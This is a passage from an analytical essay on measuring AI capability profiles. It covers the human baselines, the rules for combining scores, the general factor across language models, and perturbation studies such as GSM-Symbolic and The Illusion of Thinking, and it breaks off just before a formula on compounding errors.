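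The tests' maximum scores also affect J. Full marks on the 15 competition problems give a z-score of 2.50, while 100% on the visual puzzles gives 1.57, so a model that made no mistakes on either test would have a J of 0.47 and count as somewhat jagged. This may explain some of the difference in J between the two Gemini models, because the older one already had 13.2 of the 15 points in mathematics and had far more room to improve on the puzzles.

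### Which people set the human level

Researchers often compare models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to replace these groups with the population of the world. They give each question a level based on how few people could answer it:

L = −log_B(p)

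Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, and B sets the size of a step. If B is 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 100 can answer is at level 2. Suppose half of a group of chemistry students can answer a question, but only one person in 200 worldwide can. Its level would be 0.3 if p were measured on the students, but it is 2.3 for the world's population. A model that can answer it is unremarkable compared with the students but far above the ordinary person worldwide.

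Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on these questions. Romero and colleagues start from published human results, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and use a language model to estimate how the success rate would change if the whole world took the test. In the prompt, they describe the people who took the test and instruct the model to allow for differences in age, schooling and language, and for what adults forget after school. To check the method, they had the model predict whole samples' results from those of subgroups, and the best version made only small errors. This result is encouraging, but subgroups of test-takers may differ less from one another than from people who would never have taken the test.

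After adjusting B for each ability, Romero and colleagues found that current models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. This agrees with GPT-5's nearly full marks for general knowledge. They used only text questions, however, so their results don't cover vision.

A statistical model from September 2026 takes another approach and treats groups of people as additional test-takers alongside the language models. There are nine groups, ranging from the average person to committees of experts. Every test-taker has four abilities, and its expected score on a benchmark is:

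score = c + (1 − c) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

The θs are the test-taker's four abilities, and the a's are weights for how much the benchmark draws on each. b is the benchmark's difficulty, and c is the score expected from random guessing. S is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated the abilities and weights from the scores, then named each ability after the benchmarks most closely tied to it.

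| Ability | Benchmarks most closely tied to it | Where the best language models stand |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Difficult science and mathematics questions | Above all nine human groups |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software work | About level with skilled generalists |
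| Legacy question answering | Older quizzes, mostly solved | Unclear, as these tests have no scores for frontier models |

In science, the best language model scored 80.9% on one set of chemistry questions, while experts scored 43.3%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a test on which experts get fewer than half the answers right probably measures a little knowledge of the whole field rather than the ability to do research in it.

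The human comparisons also rest on very little data. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so few, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of four abilities. The researchers had to add assumptions, for instance that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that a new model tends to improve on its predecessor. The runs then produced the same four abilities, but four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently, with the best language models below the average person in fluid intelligence instead of above.

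Both versions fit the scores equally well. The science result is fairly reliable because it is almost the same in both, but we can't yet tell from the data whether the best models have passed the average person at abstract puzzles.

### How the aggregation rule changes the distance

Suppose a system scores 90 on four abilities and 10 on a fifth, and that 100 on each is the human standard. The arithmetic mean is 74. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five scores, is 58. The minimum is 10. The system is therefore 26, 42 or 90 points from the human standard, depending on how the scores are combined.

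The rule also determines how much each improvement raises the overall score. Raising one of the strong abilities from 90 to 100 adds two points to the arithmetic mean, and so does raising the weak one from 10 to 20. With the geometric mean, the first improvement adds about one point and the second almost nine. With the minimum, the first adds nothing.

All three rules are special cases of the power mean, which Prunty and colleagues use to judge how well AI systems suit different kinds of work:

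M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The x's are the scores and the w's are weights that add up to 1. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The lower p is, the less a high score can make up for a low one.

Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores on ten equally weighted abilities, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean. But they also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits taking the minimum much better. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 57%, while its geometric mean and minimum are both zero because it scored zero on memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% would be severely limited if it had no memory storage, and they recommend reporting the whole profile with the total.

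Different tasks call for different rules for combining scores. Prunty and colleagues point out that somebody who forgets planned tasks can make up for it with careful planning, but excellent spatial reasoning doesn't help a driver who can't remember how to operate a car. If the aim is to judge whether a system matches a well-educated adult in every ability, a rule that stays close to the lowest score seems more suitable, because such an adult wouldn't score zero on any of them. But the result then depends on that one score, so a badly designed test, or an ability that hardly matters, could make a very capable system look weak.

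The rule matters much less when we compare models with each other. Prunty and colleagues profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI and tried a wide range of values for p. On average, nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise rankings stayed the same, and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained first for 17 of 18 kinds of work. This is largely because the six systems have similar strengths and weaknesses. People's strengths and weaknesses differ from theirs, so the measured distance from the human level depends on the choice of p even when the ranking of models can be quite stable.

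### How the choice of tasks shapes a profile

Researchers want tests that distinguish the best models from one another, so they tend to choose questions that those models sometimes fail. Once models master a test, researchers often replace it with a harder one. The tests in use can therefore make models' weaknesses look more common than they are.

Suppose there are 1,000 everyday tasks that people can always do, and a model can do 950 of them. Someone builds a test from 50 tasks that the model fails and 50 that it passes. People score 100% on this test and the model scores 50%, even though it can do 95% of all the tasks. The test reveals real weaknesses but is a poor way to estimate how common they are. Training has the opposite effect, making the model look more capable than it is, if developers take inspiration from well-known tests, as Sutskever says they do. A capability profile may therefore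 exaggerate both the model's strengths and its weaknesses.

Tests also don't always measure what their names suggest. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) examines this with a method called ADeLe, which rates a question's demands on 18 scales covering abilities, knowledge and other sources of difficulty. Each scale runs from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. GPT-4o used the researchers' written instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. In one example, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

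Most of the benchmarks did not require understanding other minds or spatial reasoning, so a profile based on them would reveal almost nothing about either. A civil service exam that was supposed to test logical reasoning also required considerable ability in most other areas. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, later analyzed 14 benchmarks and found that nine measured none of the abilities their designers had claimed. The team has an interest in this conclusion because it is promoting an alternative to ordinary benchmark scores, and the figure depends on its own criteria for what counts as measuring an ability. Still, a low score on a "reasoning" benchmark may be caused by something else the questions require.

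Hendrycks and colleagues avoid some of these problems because they chose their list from a theory of human abilities rather than from the failures of current models. But a test that works for people may measure something else in a machine. A person has to make an effort to remember a list of words, while a language model still has the whole list in its context window. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for working memory in text. Prunty and colleagues warn that a model may pass a test about other people's beliefs by matching it to similar tests in its training data.

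Zhou and colleagues doubt that working memory and processing speed are informative for AI systems at all. Those two abilities make up 20% of the AGI score. Without them, GPT-5 would have 50 of the remaining 80 points, or 62.5%. The change is small, but it comes entirely from the choice of which abilities to count.

A more serious worry is that factor analysis finds only abilities on which people differ. The ADeLe Team notes, in discussing generations of AI models, that factor analysis will miss an ability shared by almost every member of a group, because that ability explains none of the differences between them. The same applies to people. Nearly every adult understands that a cup behind a screen still exists, so there is little reason to include this in tests that compare adults. A list of abilities built from human differences could therefore leave out the ones that machines lack. Hendrycks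 and colleagues partly address this by including common sense and asking whether events in a video are physically plausible.

### Whether profiles predict performance on other tasks

If a profile describes real abilities, it should help predict how a model does on tasks that weren't in the test. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. They define a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. When measuring one scale, they leave out questions that demand more on any other scale, so that other difficulties don't distort the estimate. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

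The researchers trained a separate program for each model to estimate the chance that the model would answer a question correctly. The program's inputs were the question's 18 demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. The researchers measured the program's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

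The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for benchmarks that the program had never seen. So the models' failures were fairly predictable, although one Daily Nous reader had called them completely unpredictable. But on a new benchmark the program put about one pair in four in the wrong order, which is a high error rate for anyone who has to rely on a particular answer.

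The decline on new benchmarks was larger for reasoning models, at 0.05 to 0.11, than for the others, at 0.01 to 0.06. On the different-competence reading, we might expect profiles to become less useful as tasks become less familiar. Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the decline to their benchmarks, which had few questions for many combinations of demands and too few very hard questions to reveal the limits of the stronger models. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

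It also doesn't prove that there are 18 separate abilities. Demanding questions tend to be hard for every model, so a predictor could do fairly well just by estimating overall difficulty. The ADeLe Team replies that one dimension alone predicts much less well than several together. That is a reason to use more than one number, but the right number could still be far below 18. (Whether a single general factor explains most of the differences between models is a separate question, which requires comparing their scores across tests.)

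One result in the profiles does favour the scattered-gaps reading. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained in step-by-step reasoning scored higher in logic, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The higher scores on social questions are surprising because people usually associate this training with mathematics and code. However, there were only about 300 such questions, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution.

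Prunty and colleagues used a similar method to study work. They rated 19,535 benchmark questions and used the results to estimate eight abilities for each of six AI systems. All six had similar profiles, strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about how to use objects, and object permanence. The Gemini 3 models were ahead mainly in planning and combining information. The common pattern suggests that the weaknesses are not specific to one company's training, although six systems from two companies are a small sample.

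The shape of the profile depends heavily on statistical assumptions. On average, the systems correctly answered 59.0% of the questions that required factual knowledge and 56.8% of those that required reasoning about objects, but their estimated abilities were 5.59 and 1.22 on a logarithmic scale. Most questions require several abilities, so the statistical model's assumptions determine how a wrong answer affects the estimate of each one. Prunty and colleagues tested the model on 20 simulated systems with known abilities and recovered their profiles well. However, they had generated the simulated answers with the same assumptions, and they say that the test doesn't show whether real tasks work this way. They also don't assume that a given level means the same thing for different abilities, so it is hard to say how much weaker one ability is than another.

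In a survey of what jobs require, 410 employees in six broad areas of work each chose the five most important activities in their job, then divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most for each activity. The answers were similar across jobs, with planning, memory and language near the top. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 activities under the standard settings.

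Employees rarely chose object permanence or spatial reasoning. Prunty and colleagues suspect that people overlook these abilities because they use them without noticing, much as Minsky thought. If so, the survey gives too little weight to some of the AI systems' weakest abilities and makes the systems look more suitable than they are. The survey may also overstate what a machine needs, since a model may write a program without the planning that a human programmer needs. Prunty and colleagues haven't yet compared their suitability scores with how well the systems do the work, so the scores can help people choose where to run a trial but can't predict its result.

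## Correlations between tests across models

Karpathy gave no data for his remark that people's abilities are "highly correlated", but psychologists have gathered plenty since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Researchers have run similar analyses on language models and found that the models' scores correlate even more strongly than people's. This fits the scattered-gaps reading, which implies that a model that does well on one test will do well on most others, but scores can also correlate for reasons that have little to do with a general ability, such as later models being better at everything.

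### The general factor in people

The positive manifold is the finding that scores on almost any two mental tests correlate positively across people. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. People with better verbal skills also tend to have better spatial skills, have better memories and process information faster.

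Principal component analysis is a way to find out how much of the variation in scores a single dimension can capture. The researcher first converts the scores on each test to z-scores, based on the average and standard deviation of the test-takers themselves. The first principal component is then the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from one test-taker to the next. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, and r isn't negative, this component explains the following share of the total variation:

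share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With ten tests, the share is 10% if r is 0, 55% if r is 0.5 and 100% if r is 1. With two tests, the share is 50% even if they are uncorrelated, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

Researchers call the first principal component a general factor if it is large and every test has a positive weight in it. Many psychologists prefer factor analysis, which separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one, so its percentages of variation aren't strictly comparable with those from principal component analysis. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores.

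Psychologists disagree about what the general factor is. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the statistical regularity from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that scores would correlate without such a capacity if every test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them. Other psychologists think scores correlate because abilities help one another develop. The general factor predicts school and job performance whichever explanation is right.

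### Models as the test-takers

Researchers apply this method to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. Ryan Burnell and colleagues were the first to do so, in 2023, with 29 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that they found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks and settled on three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors correlated with one another, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as expected with so few language models.

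Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Across these models, scores on every pair of the 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

They expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor: reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. That model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. An acceptable fit came from a model with the general factor and a single group combining knowledge with reading and writing. So the general factor carried over from people to language models, but psychologists' division of narrower abilities did not carry over neatly.

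The correlations are higher than in people partly because chance errors, which weaken correlations, affect models' scores less. People get tired or lose concentration, while a model can answer thousands of questions, and Federiakin (2025) notes in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that measurement error becomes tiny on tests that long. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also rather alike, since nine of the 12 consisted of questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. But similarity can't explain the whole difference, because even people's scores on the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

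*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even stronger factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks.

The research organisation Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks ranked models. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This small difference is some evidence against the different-competence reading, on which scores should correlate mainly between similar tests. However, some pairs had only five models in common, and the categories were broad.

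### One number for every model

Epoch AI builds on these correlations in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as:

score = S(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. α controls how quickly scores rise with capability on that benchmark, and S is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated C at 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 would score 79%.

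The method allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. But the formula implies that a model with a higher C will score higher on every benchmark, so it can't represent one model being better at code and another at images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and chose it for simplicity. The formula works fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

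The prediction errors show where models specialise. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such patterns. The first component explained about half the variation and had positive weights on the main benchmarks. The second combined good performance on long computer tasks with poor performance on video and very hard mathematics. The author couldn't think of a name for it until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

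Claudiness was only borderline significant, so it might be partly noise. But it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents, and Epoch AI reads it as a sign that this work did not make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Training with verifiable rewards on different tasks could produce this kind of specialisation. The first component's share is lower here than in the other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and included video and computer use.

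### Why unrelated skills can correlate

Suppose a company releases one model a year and tests each on crosswords and on reading X-rays. The two skills have nothing in common, and separate teams work on them. These are invented scores:

| Release year | Crosswords | X-rays | Crosswords, compared with trend | X-rays, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 22 | 19 | +2 | −1 |
| 2023 | 38 | 43 | −2 | +3 |
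| 2024 | 58 | 57 | −2 | −3 |
| 2025 | 82 | 81 | +2 | +1 |

The crossword and X-ray scores correlate at 0.99, and the first principal component explains more than 99% of their variation, because both skills improve by 20 points a year. Once we subtract that trend, the correlation is zero, so a model that is unusually good at crosswords for its year is no more likely than other models to be unusually good at reading X-rays. The first component's share falls to 50%, the minimum for two tests.

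Real benchmark data have the same problem. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates tend to correlate more highly. One of its data sets runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which would rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer checked how much of the general factor this explains. He had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variation. He then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model lay above or below the line. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell to 77%. So release date inflates the general factor, but most of it remains, unlike in the crossword example.

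A linear trend can't remove everything that makes one model better than another. Two models released on the same day may differ greatly in size, and the larger one will usually do better on most tests. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters.

In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including logic puzzles, sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. When he included size in the statistical model and assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and scores, the largest factor's share fell to 41%.

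But this doesn't show that size was responsible for the dominant factor, because the largest factor's share was also 41% when Kearns made only the S-shaped adjustment. That adjustment had already split up the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. A simpler calculation in the thesis is more informative. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores that each model's size would predict. A correlation of 0.48 is about as high as the average correlation between people's test scores.

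Even a factor that came entirely from size could reflect a general ability. In the crossword example, the company had to improve each skill separately, but if a model gets better at law, grammar and mathematics when its developer makes it larger, a single change has improved all three. Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment in which Google researchers tested different sizes of PaLM 2, an earlier language model, on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, though not at the same rate on every benchmark. But a larger model can also store more separate facts and tricks, so this result doesn't show whether the skills have anything in common besides their dependence on size.

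Shared training data raise a similar difficulty. Most language models learn from overlapping internet text, and a model that has seen more of it will probably know more law and more biology. Many models on Hugging Face are also modified versions of the same few originals. Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of their sample partly for this reason, but the last filtering step compared models by name and size, so related models with different names could remain. The results were much the same in two larger samples, which suggests that duplicates didn't cause them but doesn't rule out an effect of shared origins.

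### Did the general factor peak in 2024?

Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor rose and then fell as developers began to specialise. He divided 22 models into four periods and ran a separate analysis for each, using four of the five benchmarks (all but graduate-level science):

| Period | Models | Share of variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
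| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In his account, companies first followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, so all abilities improved together. Later they took different approaches, including step-by-step reasoning, tools and extra training on code. He thinks that in the last period a new dimension began to separate models that reason at length from models that rely on recall.

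The last period's four models are far too few to support this. A small group can easily produce such a figure by chance. In one of his checks, Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark many times, which removes any real relationship between benchmarks, and ran the analysis again. With seven models, about one shuffle in 20 produced a first component that explained at least 64% of the variation. With four models, high figures would be even more common. Krakauer says he can't confirm a second dimension in the last period, and his checks found no significant second component in any of the other groups of models. The rise depends on only three models from before March 2023.

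The fall between the two middle periods has somewhat better support. When graduate-level science is included, the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Both periods are short, so general improvement over time can't explain much of the fall. Krakauer's test for a sudden change found a significant one in early 2024, but he cautions that the test doesn't suit the data well.

Correlations may also have fallen because the models were approaching full marks. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between these periods. As scores near the maximum, the differences between models shrink and chance makes up more of what is left, so correlations can fall even if the models are no more specialised than before. Krakauer says that a benchmark becomes useless for this kind of analysis once the best models are near the maximum, but he attributes the decline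 to real differences in how companies built their models.

He also concludes that, beneath the general factor, a gain in one ability comes at the expense of another. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. But the method would produce roughly this average even if there were no trade-offs. All five benchmarks had almost the same weight in the first component, so removing it leaves each model with scores that add up to about zero. If one score is above zero, the others must on average be below it. With five such scores that vary equally, the average correlation has to be −1/4, which is close to his result.

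Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53. These correlations suggest two loose groups of abilities, but they don't show that getting better at science makes a model worse at arithmetic.

Krakauer considers a change in the makeup of the general factor even more important. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the analysis rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, which he links to the arrival of tools and step-by-step reasoning. However, removing that model from the complete set rotates the component by 5.6 degrees, so a single unusual model could account for most of the change. The change is also small, since two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart are nearly identical.

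Krakauer suggests that if models were approaching AGI, a single component should come to account for their performance across tasks. He takes the decline as a sign that they are instead moving towards a collection of specialised abilities. But the size of the component depends on how models differ from one another, not on how good they are. The general factor could be perfect among very weak models and almost absent among systems that all matched people at everything.

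### Why a general factor doesn't make a profile human

For the same reason, a strong general factor provides very little evidence about whether models' profiles resemble people's. Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 on mathematics and 20, 25 and 30 on everyday scenes. The scores correlate perfectly, and one component explains all the variation. Yet each model scores 60 points higher on mathematics than on everyday scenes, while ordinary people might score 40 on the mathematics and 93 on the scenes. The analysis does not show this difference because it first subtracts the models' average on each test and never compares that average with people's.

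Haznitrama and colleagues found something similar with real models. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to study particular mental functions, and gave them to ten models. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. In a search task, the test-taker has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes that can't contain one. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the rule for matching cards changes without warning, and the test-taker has to infer the new rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

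A model's average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 ordinary benchmarks. Developers are unlikely to have paid much attention to card sorting, so this is some evidence that the general factor extends beyond what they train for. The image version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. The scattered-gaps reading predicts that a few tests will be largely unrelated to the general factor, and this may be one of them. But with ten models, a standard 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be fairly high.

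People scored about 81% on the image version of the matrices but only about 44% on a version made of letters and symbols, while the models generally did better with text. In the search task, people mainly had trouble remembering their earlier moves. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see those moves. The models could always see the earlier moves but had trouble using them, and several scored near zero on the hard image version.

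Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the same versions of the tests were hard for people and for models. The patterns of difficulty for any two people typically correlated at about 0.79. The correlation with people was 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.72 for GPT-5, but near zero or negative for the other eight models. So a set of tests can agree closely with the general factor even when most of the models struggle with different versions than people do. The pattern may become more human as models improve, since the two leading models came closest to people, but two models and 11 people are too few to establish this.

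### Achievement or intelligence

Even if the general factor is real, it could reflect achievement rather than intelligence. Ilić and Gignac use "achievement" for performance that depends on training and expertise, and reserve "intelligence" for the ability to solve new problems. Students who have taken more courses will do better on nearly all exams, so their grades would produce a strong general factor even if none of them were especially quick to learn anything new.

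Ilić and Gignac cite an example from the psychologist Douglas Detterman. In 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its designers had built it for that game, and Detterman expected it to do poorly on reasoning tasks. He proposed giving such a machine a new set of intelligence tests written by experts. At the easier level, the designers could add data and algorithms after learning what was on the tests. Detterman would count a machine as intelligent only if it passed the harder level, where it could use only the data and algorithms it already had.

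Language models arguably meet part of the harder standard, since developers know they shouldn't train on the benchmarks themselves, but avoiding the exact questions achieves little if the training data contain thousands of similar ones. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor is intelligence or achievement, and call it "artificial general ability". Their data couldn't have settled this, because none of their tests was a good measure of reasoning about new problems.

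There is still a reasonable case that the factor reflects real generality. It persists after researchers account for release date or size, and it connects benchmarks in different subjects almost as closely as benchmarks in the same one. It also helps to predict other results, such as time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues' capability numbers explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, while the median for individual benchmarks was 62%. Capability numbers and time horizons both rise with release date, which must account for some of the agreement. If the correlations between people's test scores count as evidence of general intelligence, it would be inconsistent to dismiss similar correlations between models' scores without giving a reason.

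The best reason is that developers work on many abilities at once. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, where developers have to pay separately for progress on each ability and do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. High scores in law, chemistry and music are impressive in a person partly because nobody has time to train intensively for everything, but a company with billions of dollars can come much closer to doing that.

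The general factor therefore favours the scattered-gaps reading only slightly. It rules out a version of the different-competence reading in which models are collections of skills that rise and fall independently, but not one in which the skills rise together because developers train for all of them. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers haven't trained for and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. Outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so it is hard for them to say what would count as unusual.

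## Experiments that alter or simplify a task

Correlations between tests are hard to interpret because models differ in many ways at once. A researcher can avoid most of this problem by giving the same model two versions of one task. In a perturbation study, the researcher keeps the required reasoning the same and changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the names, the numbers, an irrelevant detail or how familiar the wording is. If the score drops a lot, the model probably relied on something other than the required reasoning, unless the change unintentionally made the task harder. Much of the debate about these studies is over whether the change had that effect.

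### Probable answers, new numbers and irrelevant details

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because language models learn by predicting the next word, they should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues expected the probability of the question to matter too, but less.

One of their tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps however probable the sentence is, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

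The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did nearly as well on its worst messages as GPT-4 had done on its best, but the probability of the answer still affected its accuracy. The same effect appeared when o1 decoded Pig Latin, reversed a list of words or swapped articles with the words before them. The model also tended to write more text before answering when the answer was improbable.

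A person who has decoded half of a familiar proverb will guess the rest, so some sensitivity to probability is compatible with general reasoning. But the models often failed at a mechanical procedure when guessing didn't help, and this counts against them.

Nezhurina and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, used a much shorter problem: if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does each of her brothers have? The answer is three, because Alice is also a sister. They reported a "dramatic breakdown" in all the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They also gave the models control problems of similar form, which ruled out trouble with reading the sentences or handling the numbers. These controls make the result more convincing than a list of odd mistakes, but they don't show whether the models lacked a general ability or kept missing one step.

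*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), a paper from Apple, turned problems from GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school word problems, into templates for new versions with different names and numbers. Another variant added a statement irrelevant to the answer. In Mitchell's example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185. Every model tested did worse with the added statements, and the largest drop was about 65%.

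This is good evidence that those models were partly matching problems to familiar patterns. But nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a pupil might also assume that the small kiwis were mentioned for a reason. Without people's scores on the same altered problems, we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to language models.

All of these results come from models from 2023 and 2024, and harmless extra details seem to matter much less now. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant clauses to 100 everyday choices, such as that the couch someone needs to move has a light gray fabric cover. Across ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the clauses changed the models' choices by at most 2.3 percentage points.

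A gray cover, though, doesn't suggest a particular wrong answer the way five small kiwis suggest a subtraction. Models still have trouble with details that suggest a calculation. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, impossible requests that contained plenty of numbers to calculate with. The more numbers a request had, the less often the models pointed out that it was impossible.

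### Long puzzles and *The Illusion of Thinking*

Largely the same group at Apple later made puzzles longer instead of rewording problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) used four puzzles, including the best known of them, the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves without requiring any new knowledge.

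"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that reason at length before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with versions that answer directly, giving both the same total amount of computation. The direct models did better on simple puzzles, the reasoning models did better on moderately complex ones, and both failed on the most complex. The reasoning models also wrote less once the puzzles became too hard for them. Many readers took these results as proof that the models' reasoning was an illusion.

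Critics soon found problems with the design. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the original River Crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people.

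Critics also objected that the longest solutions wouldn't fit in an answer. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes at least 32,767 moves. If each move takes ten tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the solution takes more than 300,000 tokens, well beyond what the tested models could output.

Even a solution that fits has to be free of mistakes. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a model of compounding errors to explain why long solutions are hard for such systems. In the simplest version, the model gets each move right with probability q, and one wrong move spoils the solution:

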